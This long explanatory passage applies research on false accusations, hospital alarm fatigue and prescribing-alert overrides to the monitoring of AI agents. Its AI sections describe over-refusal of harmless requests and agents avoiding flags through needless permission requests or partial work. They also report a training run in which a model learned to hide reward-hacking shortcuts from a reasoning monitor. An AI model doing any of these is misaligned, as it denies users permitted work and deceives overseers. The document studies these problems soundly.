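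Some groups could not punish. In others, each punishment point took three tokens from the target (regular punishment) or six (strong punishment). With accurate records, average earnings per round were 22.8 tokens without punishment, 23.7 with regular punishment and 25.5 with strong punishment. When 10 percent of contributions were misreported, average earnings were lowest with regular punishment, at 19.1 tokens, compared with 22.0 without punishment and 23.5 with strong punishment.

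The strength of the evidence for this depends on the test. According to the abstract of the 2012 journal version, regular punishment significantly reduced earnings, and a regression in the earlier version supports this. But the difference was not statistically significant in a simpler comparison of group averages (*p* = 0.32). The evidence that regular punishment was worse than strong punishment is firmer.

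Strong punishment worked better because it persuaded more people to contribute. With misreported records, students contributed 80 percent of the time under strong punishment and 48 percent under regular punishment. These rates imply that about 92 percent of the records showing "no contribution" were correct under regular punishment, but only about 71 percent under strong punishment, because there were fewer real offenders and more contributors to misreport. The people falsely accused under strong punishment also faced harsher penalties.

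People who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Ambrus and Greiner estimate that this effect was roughly a third as large when the record had wrongly shown no contribution as when the record had been correct.

A likely explanation is that everyone saw the public record. Contributors who saw that their own record was wrong could understand why the others had punished them, whereas punishment after a correct record looked like spite. If this explanation is right, innocent people accept a wrongful penalty more readily when they can see its cause. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary how much people knew about the error. Understanding why they were punished also didn't remove the effect completely.

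Changing who decides on punishment may help. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, had groups vote on whether to punish a member. Groups that voted cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished individually, whether monitoring was accurate or inaccurate. This seems to be mainly because a majority seldom supports punishing someone who has contributed.

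Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, found that centralising punishment ended the punishment of contributors but did not increase cooperation. An arrangement can therefore protect the innocent without better deterring the guilty, so the two effects need to be checked separately.

### Waiting for a second offence

Players in the public-goods games had trouble judging one another over time because they couldn't tell whether a low contribution was someone's first or fifth. The Bonn experiment changed the players' labels every round, and the Australian one showed the others' records in random order.

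In a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, 384 people at Harvard played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can pay to give the other a benefit larger than the payment. Both do well if both cooperate, but in any single round each does better by refusing. After every round, there was a 7/8 probability that the game would continue with the same partner.

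In the main conditions, one choice in eight came out as the opposite of what the player intended. Players knew when this happened to their own choices but not to their partner's, so when a partner didn't cooperate, they couldn't be sure it was deliberate.

These errors differ from wrongful flags because the partner did lose the benefit when a player's choice was reversed. They are more like an agent's command misfiring than a monitor misreading a correct command. But the partner, like a reviewer, has to decide whether one bad signal is enough to act on.

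Most players gave their partner the benefit of the doubt. In games with errors where cooperation could be sustained, they cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time right after a partner's first refusal, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. The evidence that players forgave after cooperation had broken down is weaker because the ranges overlap. They returned to cooperating 18 to 33 percent of the time in games with errors and 6 to 28 percent in games without.

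Patience makes sense because even a cooperative partner is likely to refuse by accident at some point. Suppose a partner always means to cooperate and the game lasts eight rounds, roughly the average. The chance of at least one accidental refusal is 1 − (7/8)<sup>8</sup>, or about 66 percent. A player who retaliates at the first refusal would therefore punish about two in three such partners, while a player who waits for two refusals in a row would punish only about one in ten.

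Many players used rules of this kind, such as retaliating once after two refusals and then cooperating again. These rules earned more than uncooperative ones when the benefits of cooperation were large enough. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, always refusing earned the most. This fits the earlier theoretical result that leniency works best when the temptation to violate is small.

In the games with the largest benefits, players cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors and 82 percent of the time when one choice in sixteen was reversed. When one in eight was reversed, cooperation fell to 59 percent. In every condition, a substantial minority seemed never to cooperate, whatever their partner did. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and found a significant effect in the same direction, according to a replication atlas's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast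 to Forgive*.

We can't be sure why people were patient at Harvard and quick to punish in Bonn, because the games differ in many ways. One reason may be that a Harvard player could wait to see whether the same partner refused again, and risked a profitable relationship by retaliating. A Bonn player had to judge each figure on its own and usually lost only a token or two by punishing. An operator who wants reviewers to be patient with a first flag therefore has reason to show them the agent's earlier record and to ensure that whoever orders an unnecessary suspension loses something by it.

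### Models that refuse harmless requests

Little of this carries over directly to language models, but training can teach a model to avoid anything that resembles a violation.

The best-known example is over-refusal, in which safety training leads a model to decline harmless requests that look like harmful ones. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark, contains 250 safe prompts, including questions about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, since a model could score perfectly on the safe ones by never refusing anything. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 machine-written prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Models that refused more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

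These benchmarks show that a model can mistake the appearance of a violation for a real one, but not that wrongful penalties caused the mistake. Even if training penalised a model only when it had really helped with something dangerous, the model could still learn that words such as "kill" are risky, because those words were common in the penalised examples. Wrongful penalties would probably make the problem worse, but the benchmarks test only the finished model, so they can't separate the effect of wrongful penalties from the effect of correct ones.

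They were also designed for chatbots, where over-avoidance is fairly easy to see because the model declines to answer. An agent with tools can avoid a flag in less obvious ways, such as asking for permission it already has, taking a slower route, or finishing only part of a task. A test that counted only refusals would miss all of these. A better test would give the agent harmless tasks that require risky-looking commands, and measure how much of the work it finished, how often it asked for permission and how long it took.

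### Training with faulty penalties

Researchers could test the effect of wrongful penalties directly by training three copies of the same model. The first would receive accurate penalties. The second would receive extra penalties at random, and the third would receive the same number of extra penalties, all for one kind of harmless action, such as deleting temporary folders. The earlier calculations predict that random errors would mostly slow learning, while concentrated errors would make the model stop taking the harmless action.

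To see how far the damage spreads, researchers would have to test the third model on harmless tasks that never drew a penalty. They would also have to check whether a later round of accurate training restores the lost behaviour.

Google has published evidence on a related problem, in which the penalty depended on what the model wrote. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

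During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

The 61 percent figure is easy to misread. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the signs in its solutions. The number it mentioned would then have fallen by only 10 percent, from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The model's vocabulary changed far more than its openness about individual shortcuts, but it did become less open, and its conduct did not improve.

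In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant afterwards, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. There was only one small run of each kind, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the direction of the change fits the earlier point that training reduces flags without necessarily reducing violations.

The shortcuts in Google's run were real, so the run is evidence that a model can learn to avoid the sign that gets penalised, but not that wrongful flags cause harm. The same mechanism could affect a well-behaved agent. Suppose that before deleting a folder, an agent writes that the command can't be undone but that the project's tools will recreate the files. If a monitor flags the words "can't be undone" and the flag counts as a penalty, training favours leaving the sentence out. The operator would then no longer see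 the explanation of why the deletion was harmless.

### Accusing a model of something it did not do

Outside training, a monitor can send a model a message in the middle of a task wrongly stating that it has broken a rule. The model might apologise and confess, dispute the charge, abandon the task or carry on as before.

There is some reason to expect false confessions, because language models often give up a correct answer when a user questions it, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. But an agent accused of deleting the wrong folder, unlike a chatbot asked whether it is sure about a date, can usually check its own commands and their results. If it still confessed falsely, it would have either failed to look at that evidence or deferred to the accusation despite it.

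A test of whether a model's confessions are informative would need true accusations as well as false ones. If a model confesses to 90 percent of false charges and 90 percent of true ones, its confessions give no information about whether it is guilty. If it confesses to 90 percent of true charges and 10 percent of false ones, a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by nine. An operator who uses the agent's account to decide whether a flag was right needs both rates.

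The agent's next actions matter at least as much as its reply. An agent might accept the accusation and go on working as before, in which case the only harm would be an inaccurate record. Or it might defend itself correctly but still avoid every deletion for the rest of the session. It might also try to repair damage that never happened and cause real damage, for instance by restoring old files over newer ones. Researchers could detect all of these by giving accused and unaccused copies of an agent the same remaining work and comparing what they do. They could also vary how specific the accusation is, since an agent told which command broke which rule can check the claim, while one told only that it violated policy has to guess what to avoid.

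## Bedside alarms in hospitals

Hospital nurses answer alarms for years rather than for a single laboratory session, and some of those alarms mean that a patient is dying.

### How a monitor raises an alarm

A patient monitor takes signals from sensors on the body, such as electrodes on the chest that pick up the heart's electrical activity. It raises an alarm when a measurement stays above an upper limit or below a lower limit for a few seconds. A separate program checks for abnormal heart rhythms, called arrhythmias. The monitor also raises technical alarms, for instance when an electrode comes loose.

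A patient's ordinary movements can look like a dangerous arrhythmia on a heart monitor. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a recording in which six of seven heart signals resemble this arrhythmia, while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. The patient was probably brushing their teeth. The bedside screen displayed only two of the signals, both of which looked abnormal, so a nurse who checked it could reasonably have concluded that the false alarm was real.

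Monitors raise many such alarms partly by design. *Impact of a Safety Huddle–Based Intervention on Monitor Alarm Rates* (2017) explains that the usual settings are meant to miss as few deteriorating patients as possible, which produces many needless alarms. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to accept these alarms, according to Roger Mark, who heads a physiology laboratory at MIT. He told Kowalczyk (2011), who investigated alarm-related deaths for the Boston Globe, that a manufacturer may face a lawsuit if its monitor misses a real event, while the nurse is blamed if the monitor beeps and nobody looks.

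A manufacturer therefore faces much of the consequences of a missed event but does almost none of the work of checking alarms, so it has reason to make its monitors more sensitive than a hospital weighing both would. The same could be true of a company that sells monitors for AI agents and leaves the reviewing to its customers.

### A month in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. Monitors on 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse looking after two of these patients would have heard an alarm about every four minutes.

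Four nurse researchers then checked all 12,671 alarms for six kinds of arrhythmia. They compared the heart signals with one another and, where they could, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. If the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but blood was still pulsing through an artery, the alarm was false. When pairs of researchers judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 percent. Overall, 88.8 percent of the alarms were false, but the share varied greatly between types:

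| Alarm | Number checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic quivering instead of a heartbeat) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast beats that start in the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (beats that start in the lower chambers, at a moderate rate) | 4,361 | 95% |
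| Ventricular bradycardia (slow beats that start in the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

Drew and colleagues call these figures false-positive rates, but each is the share of alarms that were false, so overall precision was about 11 percent. A nurse who hurried to every fibrillation alarm but responded more slowly to accelerated-rhythm alarms would be following the evidence, because two thirds of the fibrillation alarms were real and accelerated rhythms need no treatment even when they are real.

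A single patient produced 5,725 of the checked alarms, or 45 percent. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak electrical signal in most of the leads (the different views of the heart that the electrodes provide). One lead had a strong enough signal, and Drew and colleagues think the monitor could have avoided the false alarms by using every lead. Even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too, so this patient alone doesn't explain the overall result. An operator who finds that an AI monitor is usually wrong should check whether the errors are similarly concentrated, because one badly fitting rule or one unusual agent may account for half of the wrongful flags.

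Other alarms were accurate but useless. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, so the monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. The most common alarm, which occurred 854,901 times in the month, reported extra heartbeats, though the San Francisco hospital had silenced it. Doctors in the 1960s believed that these beats led to dangerous arrhythmias and treated them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo, but monitors were still reporting the beats 25 years later.

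Even true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a serious condition, rarely called for treatment. The researchers found 168 such alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treating patients without symptoms. All 12 were life-threatening, so a monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have delayed the warning for those patients.

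### Response times after many needless alarms

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put up to six cameras in each patient's room to find out whether needless alarms slow nurses down. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports that they filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, during which the monitors and ventilators raised 5,070 alarms. An alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 76 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition were accurate but only 13 percent were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39 percent were accurate and 1 percent were actionable.

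The researchers then took alarms of potentially critical types that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter or look through a window or door. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable ones the same child had produced in the previous two hours. The table gives the median response in minutes, with the estimate from a statistical model in brackets:

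| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 (2.8) | 9.8 (7.7) |
| 30–79 | 6.3 (5.3) | 11.6 (11.5) |
| 80 or more | 16.0 (8.5) | 8.3 (15.6) |

In intensive care, responses clearly slowed as needless alarms accumulated. The pattern on the ward was less clear. The median response time there was slightly shorter after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30, but the model's estimate rises because some responses were extremely slow. The slowest quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer after 80 or more needless alarms, compared with about 18 minutes or longer after fewer than 30. The groups with the most needless alarms were also small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

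Alarm fatigue could explain these results, as Bonafide and colleagues say, but so could good judgement. They counted needless alarms from the same child, and a nurse who has had 80 of those in two hours has learned something about that child's sensors or condition. The text message sent to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so past experience with the patient was some of the best evidence available from a distance. The study was also too small to adjust for how ill each child was or how busy each nurse was. And because so few alarms were actionable, the slower responses it measured were mainly to alarms that didn't need a response.

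The group's next study was larger and had a different result. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of recent nonactionable alarms had no detectable effect on response time. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the study covered 551 hours of video, 100 children and 38 nurses in 2014 and 2015. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and a typical response took 10.4 minutes.

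According to HealthDay, nurses responded faster if they had less than a year's experience or were looking after only one patient, and they became a little slower with each hour of the shift. The median response time was 6 minutes when no family member was with the child and 12 minutes when one was. The slower response with family present seems sensible, since a parent at the bedside can call for help.

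Tiredness should slow nurses over a shift, but any part of their work could tire them. The difference between new and experienced nurses is ambiguous too. The researchers suggest that years of needless alarms may matter more than those in the last two hours, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising which alarms can wait. The study's lead author, Christopher Bonafide, told HealthDay that the nurses' intuition about which alarms mattered was correct, and no delay endangered any of the 100 children. With a sample of that size, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 percent.

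### Which alarms nurses answer

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied how nurses choose which alarms to answer. They filmed the rooms of ten newborn babies in a Dutch intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours and recorded 5,451 alarms of the most serious level. A nurse arrived within 90 seconds for 26 percent of the alarms that sounded when no nurse was in the room.

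The brevity of the alarms may help explain why the response rate was so low, even though these were the most serious alarms in the unit. The most common kind, for low blood oxygen, lasted a median of 10 seconds, while nurses who came within the 90 seconds took a median of 55, so most of these alarms ended before anyone could have reached the room. Nurses also carried handheld devices that received every critical alarm. In a survey, they reported checking these devices immediately and using other information, such as the baby's history, to decide whether to go. Only 23 percent said they responded by going straight to the room.

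The odds of a nurse responding within 90 seconds were about 1.5 times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low oxygen, and rose by 15 percent for every additional 20 seconds that an alarm lasted. Nurses responded more readily to unstable babies and less readily to those with chronic illnesses. They had reasons to treat alarms differently, unlike the students in Bliss's experiment, who ignored a share of alarms that had little to distinguish them.

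Nurses responded very differently to the two babies with the most alarms, which shows why the number of alarms alone predicts so little. One baby had chronic lung disease and set off 1,573 alarms. After adjustment for the type and length of each alarm, the odds of a quick response were less than a tenth of the typical figure for the group. The other baby set off 1,284 alarms, and the odds were 1.7 times the typical figure. Ten babies are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers had picked babies who were likely to set off many alarms. But if exposure to alarms were enough to slow nurses' responses, they should have been slow to respond to both babies.

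In AI oversight, the equivalent of the nurses' handheld device is a flag that includes the command, the rule it matched and the agent's recent history. A reviewer who sees only "possible violation" has to rely on the monitor's reputation, much as the Philadelphia nurses relied on what they remembered about the patient.

### Busy hours in three emergency departments

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study, compared quiet hours with busy ones. It collected 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months, about 85 percent of them technical. The median time staff took to confirm an alarm, by pressing a button on the monitor, was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones.

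Staff took longer to respond when there were more alarms, especially to the less severe ones. The median response time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour for severe alarms, and for every 4.8 for lesser alarms. If the relationship is linear, 250 more alarms per hour would add about 2 seconds to the response to a severe alarm and 52 seconds to the response to a lesser one. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to urgent alarms by letting the others wait. The figure for severe alarms is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from 67 to 1,000 additional alarms per hour for each second of delay.

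The study can't show that false alarms caused either delay, because the researchers couldn't tell true alarms from false ones. Busy hours also bring more patients and more work, which could also cause delays. The time taken to confirm an alarm doesn't show when the patient received care, since a nurse can press the button without attending to the patient, or treat the patient first and press it later. Less serious alarms stopped on their own if the patient's readings returned to normal, but nurses still had to confirm them, so some of the long delays may have been harmless.

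Interviews with 20 staff members added an explanation unrelated to tiredness, which was that no one had the job of watching the central screens. A physician with ten years' experience said that when the nurse was away, everyone else might assume the alarm was somebody else's problem. Hospitals can fix that by naming a person to respond, even if the alarms become no more accurate.

### How researchers measure alarm fatigue

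Timing nurses' responses to alarms requires cameras or detailed logs, so many researchers ask nurses about alarm fatigue instead. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, surveyed 70 nurses in Munich with the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire. The questionnaire has nine statements, each scored from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 36. Five cover alarms' effects on the nurse, such as lost concentration or headaches. The other four cover how the ward handles alarms, for example whether staff regularly adjust the limits to suit patients' symptoms.

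The average score was 17.7, or 49 percent of the maximum. When the nurses rated their own alarm fatigue from 0 to 100 percent, the average was 47 percent. The two measures agreed only moderately for individual nurses, with a correlation of 0.52, and the four statements about the ward did not fit together well statistically. No accepted standard exists for checking either measure. A high score is not evidence of slow responses, because a nurse can get headaches from alarms and still answer every one promptly.

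The survey found no significant difference by experience or by days worked per month. This is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because the comparison groups were tiny. Only six nurses with complete answers had a year's experience or less, and they averaged 15.0, against 18.1 for the others. With so few people, the results are compatible with experienced nurses scoring anywhere from about 2 points lower to about 8 points higher. The survey also recorded time on the job rather than the number of alarms each nurse had heard.

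Other studies infer fatigue from the alarms themselves. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, counted 11.7 alarms per patient in Finnish operating rooms. Staff had silenced or acknowledged only 19 percent of them, and had changed the preset limit for 2 percent of the alarms about patients' vital signs. Jämsä and colleagues concluded that alarm fatigue was real there, but noted that alarms may also go unanswered because they end by themselves or because staff are busy treating the patient. Inferring fatigue from a large number of alarms also assumes that frequent alarms cause fatigue, which still needs testing.

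Much of the research on hospital alarms relies on nurses' self-reports, as a recent review shows. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 articles, which were included regardless of the quality of their methods. In one, 93 percent of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. By contrast, a dozen nurses told Kowalczyk that they had never seen a colleague purposely ignore one. Much of that gap may come from how the question was worded and who asked it. Self-reports are good evidence that alarms distress nurses and interrupt their work, which is a harm in itself, but they can't establish how quickly anyone responds.

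### Deaths after unanswered alarms

In spring 2023 a patient in their late sixties with lung cancer died at a veterans' hospital in Aurora, Colorado. VA OIG's *Failures by Telemetry Medical Instrument Technicians and Leaders’ Response* (2024), a report by the inspectors of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes the events. A technician was watching the patient's readings remotely when the monitor raised four of its most serious alarms for low blood oxygen within six minutes. The technician's call log then shows no outgoing call for about 19 minutes. The next call came one minute before staff found the patient without a pulse.

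The inspectors could establish little beyond these times. The technician reported telling a nursing assistant about the alarms, but neither the assistant nor the nurse could remember the patient. The technician habitually left the communication log blank, the nurse had recorded nothing, and nobody had scanned the oxygen readings into the patient's record. The inspectors could not determine when or how the nurse learned of the alarms. Because the patient was so ill, they also could not tell whether the missing records had affected the patient's care.

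These alarms were real, and the report mentions alarm fatigue as a known danger but doesn't name it as the cause. The inspection began with allegations that the technician changed alarm settings and left a communication device on "do not disturb" for long periods. An internal inquiry partly confirmed the allegations. Either fatigue from false alarms or carelessness might explain this behavior. A completed log could have supported or refuted the technician's account.

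The best-known case has firmer evidence of fatigue. In January 2010 a man died at Massachusetts General Hospital after his heart rate fell over 20 minutes. The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reported that ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the alarms or seeing the warnings on three hallway signs. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they concluded had contributed to the death. Nurses on the unit also told state investigators that constant alarms had desensitised them, which is better evidence than the failure to recall the alarms, since that is only a weak indication of why nobody responded. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because the monitor's loudest alarm, for a crisis, was switched off. According to the Globe, the investigators did not say why.

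Kowalczyk and the research institute ECRI also reviewed reports of 216 deaths between 2005 and mid-2010 that involved problems with monitor alarms. In 49 cases the hospital had said there was no warning, but the monitor's internal record showed it had worked. Often the alarm was too quiet to hear, sometimes because nurses had turned it down to escape the noise. In 25 cases staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose. In 40 it had never sounded, usually because staff had not switched on the monitor or set it up properly. In nearly 100, the manufacturers couldn't determine what had gone wrong or were still investigating.

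Turning down or switching off alarms can do more harm than one nurse's fatigue, because it also stops alert colleagues from hearing a true alarm. Likewise, an operator who looked only at how quickly reviewers answer flags would not notice if people had quietly disabled a rule or muted its notifications.

### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

The easiest remedy is to delay the alarm, because most brief dips and spikes correct themselves. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70 percent of alarms. For the Finnish operating rooms, Jämsä and colleagues calculated that lowering the blood oxygen limit from 90 to 88 percent could remove up to 30 percent of low-oxygen alarms. Adding a 10-second delay could remove up to 42 percent, and doing both could remove up to 55 percent.

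These figures are calculations from recorded alarms, so nobody tested how patients fared under the new settings. They also show the most alarms the new settings could remove, because a patient whose oxygen falls to 89 percent may keep falling, and then the lower limit only delays the alarm. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67 percent of the unit's lesser oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them. The staff could not tell from the log whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen, so they had to find out before treating those alarms as needless.

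Fitting the alarm limits to each patient would have spared the San Francisco patient who had 211 alarms an hour. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adjusting thresholds and properly preparing the skin for electrodes cut heart-related alarms by 9 to 50 percent. A hospital can also silence an alarm that never leads to treatment. After the study by Drew and colleagues, their hospital did this with the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, and expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

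Some hospitals use safety huddles, short team meetings about current risks, to identify patients who need new alarm settings. *Impact of a Safety Huddle–Based Intervention on Monitor Alarm Rates* followed 300 children who had each had more than 40 alarms in the four hours before a huddle. Children chosen when their alarm counts are high will usually have fewer alarms the next day even without intervention, so the study needed its comparison group to separate the huddle's effect from this natural fall.

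In a randomised trial, *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues assigned four hospital units to discuss the patients with the most alarms and four to carry on as usual. Alarms fell for the children whom the teams discussed, but not detectably for the units as a whole, so the nurses there would have noticed little difference. The teams probably discussed too few children to change the unit totals detectably.

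There is little evidence that staff respond better once they hear fewer needless alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses in intensive care responded effectively to 38.9 percent of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9 percent afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. The improvement is modest, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes on the units as the cause. It also can't show whether nurses responded better because they heard fewer needless alarms or because the manual taught them what to do.

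None of these studies establishes that cutting alarms saved lives, and a trial would have to be very large to do so. In Drew and colleagues' month of data, 17 of the 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If better alarms prevented a quarter of such arrests, which is optimistic because many are unrelated to a missed alarm, a trial would need about 5,800 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it randomised whole units instead of individual patients. An operator of AI agents could answer the equivalent question much sooner by planting test violations.

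## Prescribing alerts that clinicians override

A doctor who prescribes on a hospital computer enters a drug, a dose and a schedule. The software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of rules. It shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy, an interaction with another of the patient's drugs, or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order unchanged. Some systems let the doctor override with one click, and others ask for a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where overriding an alert required a password.

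The software usually records both the alert and the doctor's decision, so experts can later compare the override with the patient's chart. Bedside alarms rarely leave such good evidence. But the doctor who answers the alert also wrote the order, so an override may reflect information about the patient that the software lacks, or reluctance to admit a mistake. A person reviewing an AI agent's action usually knows less about the reasons for it than the doctor does, and has less of their own work to defend.

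### Override rates and recorded reasons

In 2006 van der Sijs and three colleagues reviewed 17 papers on prescribing alerts. The review is a chapter of van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009). Clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. The main exception was alerts about serious overdoses at one hospital, where clinicians overrode 27 percent of them, compared with 53 percent for minor overdoses and 93 percent for minor interactions. At another hospital, the override rate rose from about 50 to 75 percent over five years.

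Override rates have stayed high since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts in Saudi Arabia, more than three for every drug ordered for an inpatient. Clinicians overrode 95 percent, and no reason was recorded for 37.7 percent.

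Even these rates can understate how often doctors override alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many doctors who appeared to accept an alert later prescribed the same thing. The researchers therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons for overriding alerts were that the patient had tolerated the drug before and that the doctor "will monitor". An expert can check past tolerance against the record, but "will monitor" is only a promise, and Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that doctors kept it. In a simulation reported in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010) found that doctors mostly handled alerts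 correctly but often for the wrong reasons. Doctors who choose a reason from a menu may therefore pick the convenient option rather than the one that reflects their thinking.

### Were the overrides right?

Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are correct. A doctor with perfect judgement overrides the other 90. A careless doctor who overrides 90 at random has the same override rate, but on average overrides nine of the ten correct alerts. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a doctor is using good judgement or being careless.

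Asking experts whether the overrides were appropriate is of limited help. In this example, they would approve 81 of the careless doctor's 90 overrides, or 90 percent, because most of the alerts were wrong. EHRIntelligence reports that in 2017 and 2018, software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston raised 37,100 alerts suggesting a different dose because of a patient's kidneys. Clinicians overrode every one. Researchers judged 90.5 percent of the overrides appropriate, but only 12.5 percent of the alerts were appropriate, so anyone who ignored all of them would have scored about as well. If the 90.5 percent holds for all the alerts, about 3,500 overrides were mistakes.

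A more useful measure is how often doctors override correct alerts. In one study from the 2006 review, also on kidney doses, doctors overrode 68 percent of all alerts and 48 percent of the correct ones. They could evidently tell the difference to some extent, but they still dismissed many warnings they should have followed.

Most studies report only the share of overrides that experts approved. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study by Nanji and colleagues of 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode about 53 percent of the alerts, and 53 percent of those overrides were appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, they accepted 47, rightly overrode about 28 and wrongly overrode about 25. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 12 percent for kidney alerts to 92 percent for allergy alerts.

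Even the clinicians who override alerts most often may have good reason to. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 primary-care clinicians with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts. Experts judged 68 percent of these overrides appropriate. Many of the others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Wong and colleagues studied overrides in intensive care in 2016 and 2017. The table uses their results as Poly and colleagues report them. Harm here means an injury that the drug definitely or possibly caused.

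| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Harm per 100 inappropriate overrides | Harm per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 30.8 | 0 |

Doctors overrode kidney alerts most often, and those overrides were the most likely to be right. They rarely overrode alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but were usually wrong when they did. Anyone judging doctors by their override rate would have worried about the kidney alerts instead of the alerts for older patients.

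An earlier study by Wong and colleagues, covering 2009 to 2011, found almost the opposite for kidney alerts. Doctors overrode 74.4 percent, and only 27 percent of those overrides were appropriate. Between the two study periods, the hospital replaced its own tailored alerts with a commercial set that included many trivial ones. The override rate rose, but the share of all kidney alerts that doctors wrongly overrode fell from about 54 to 12 percent. Doctors were right to ignore far more of the later alerts, so the drop isn't evidence that they had become more careful.

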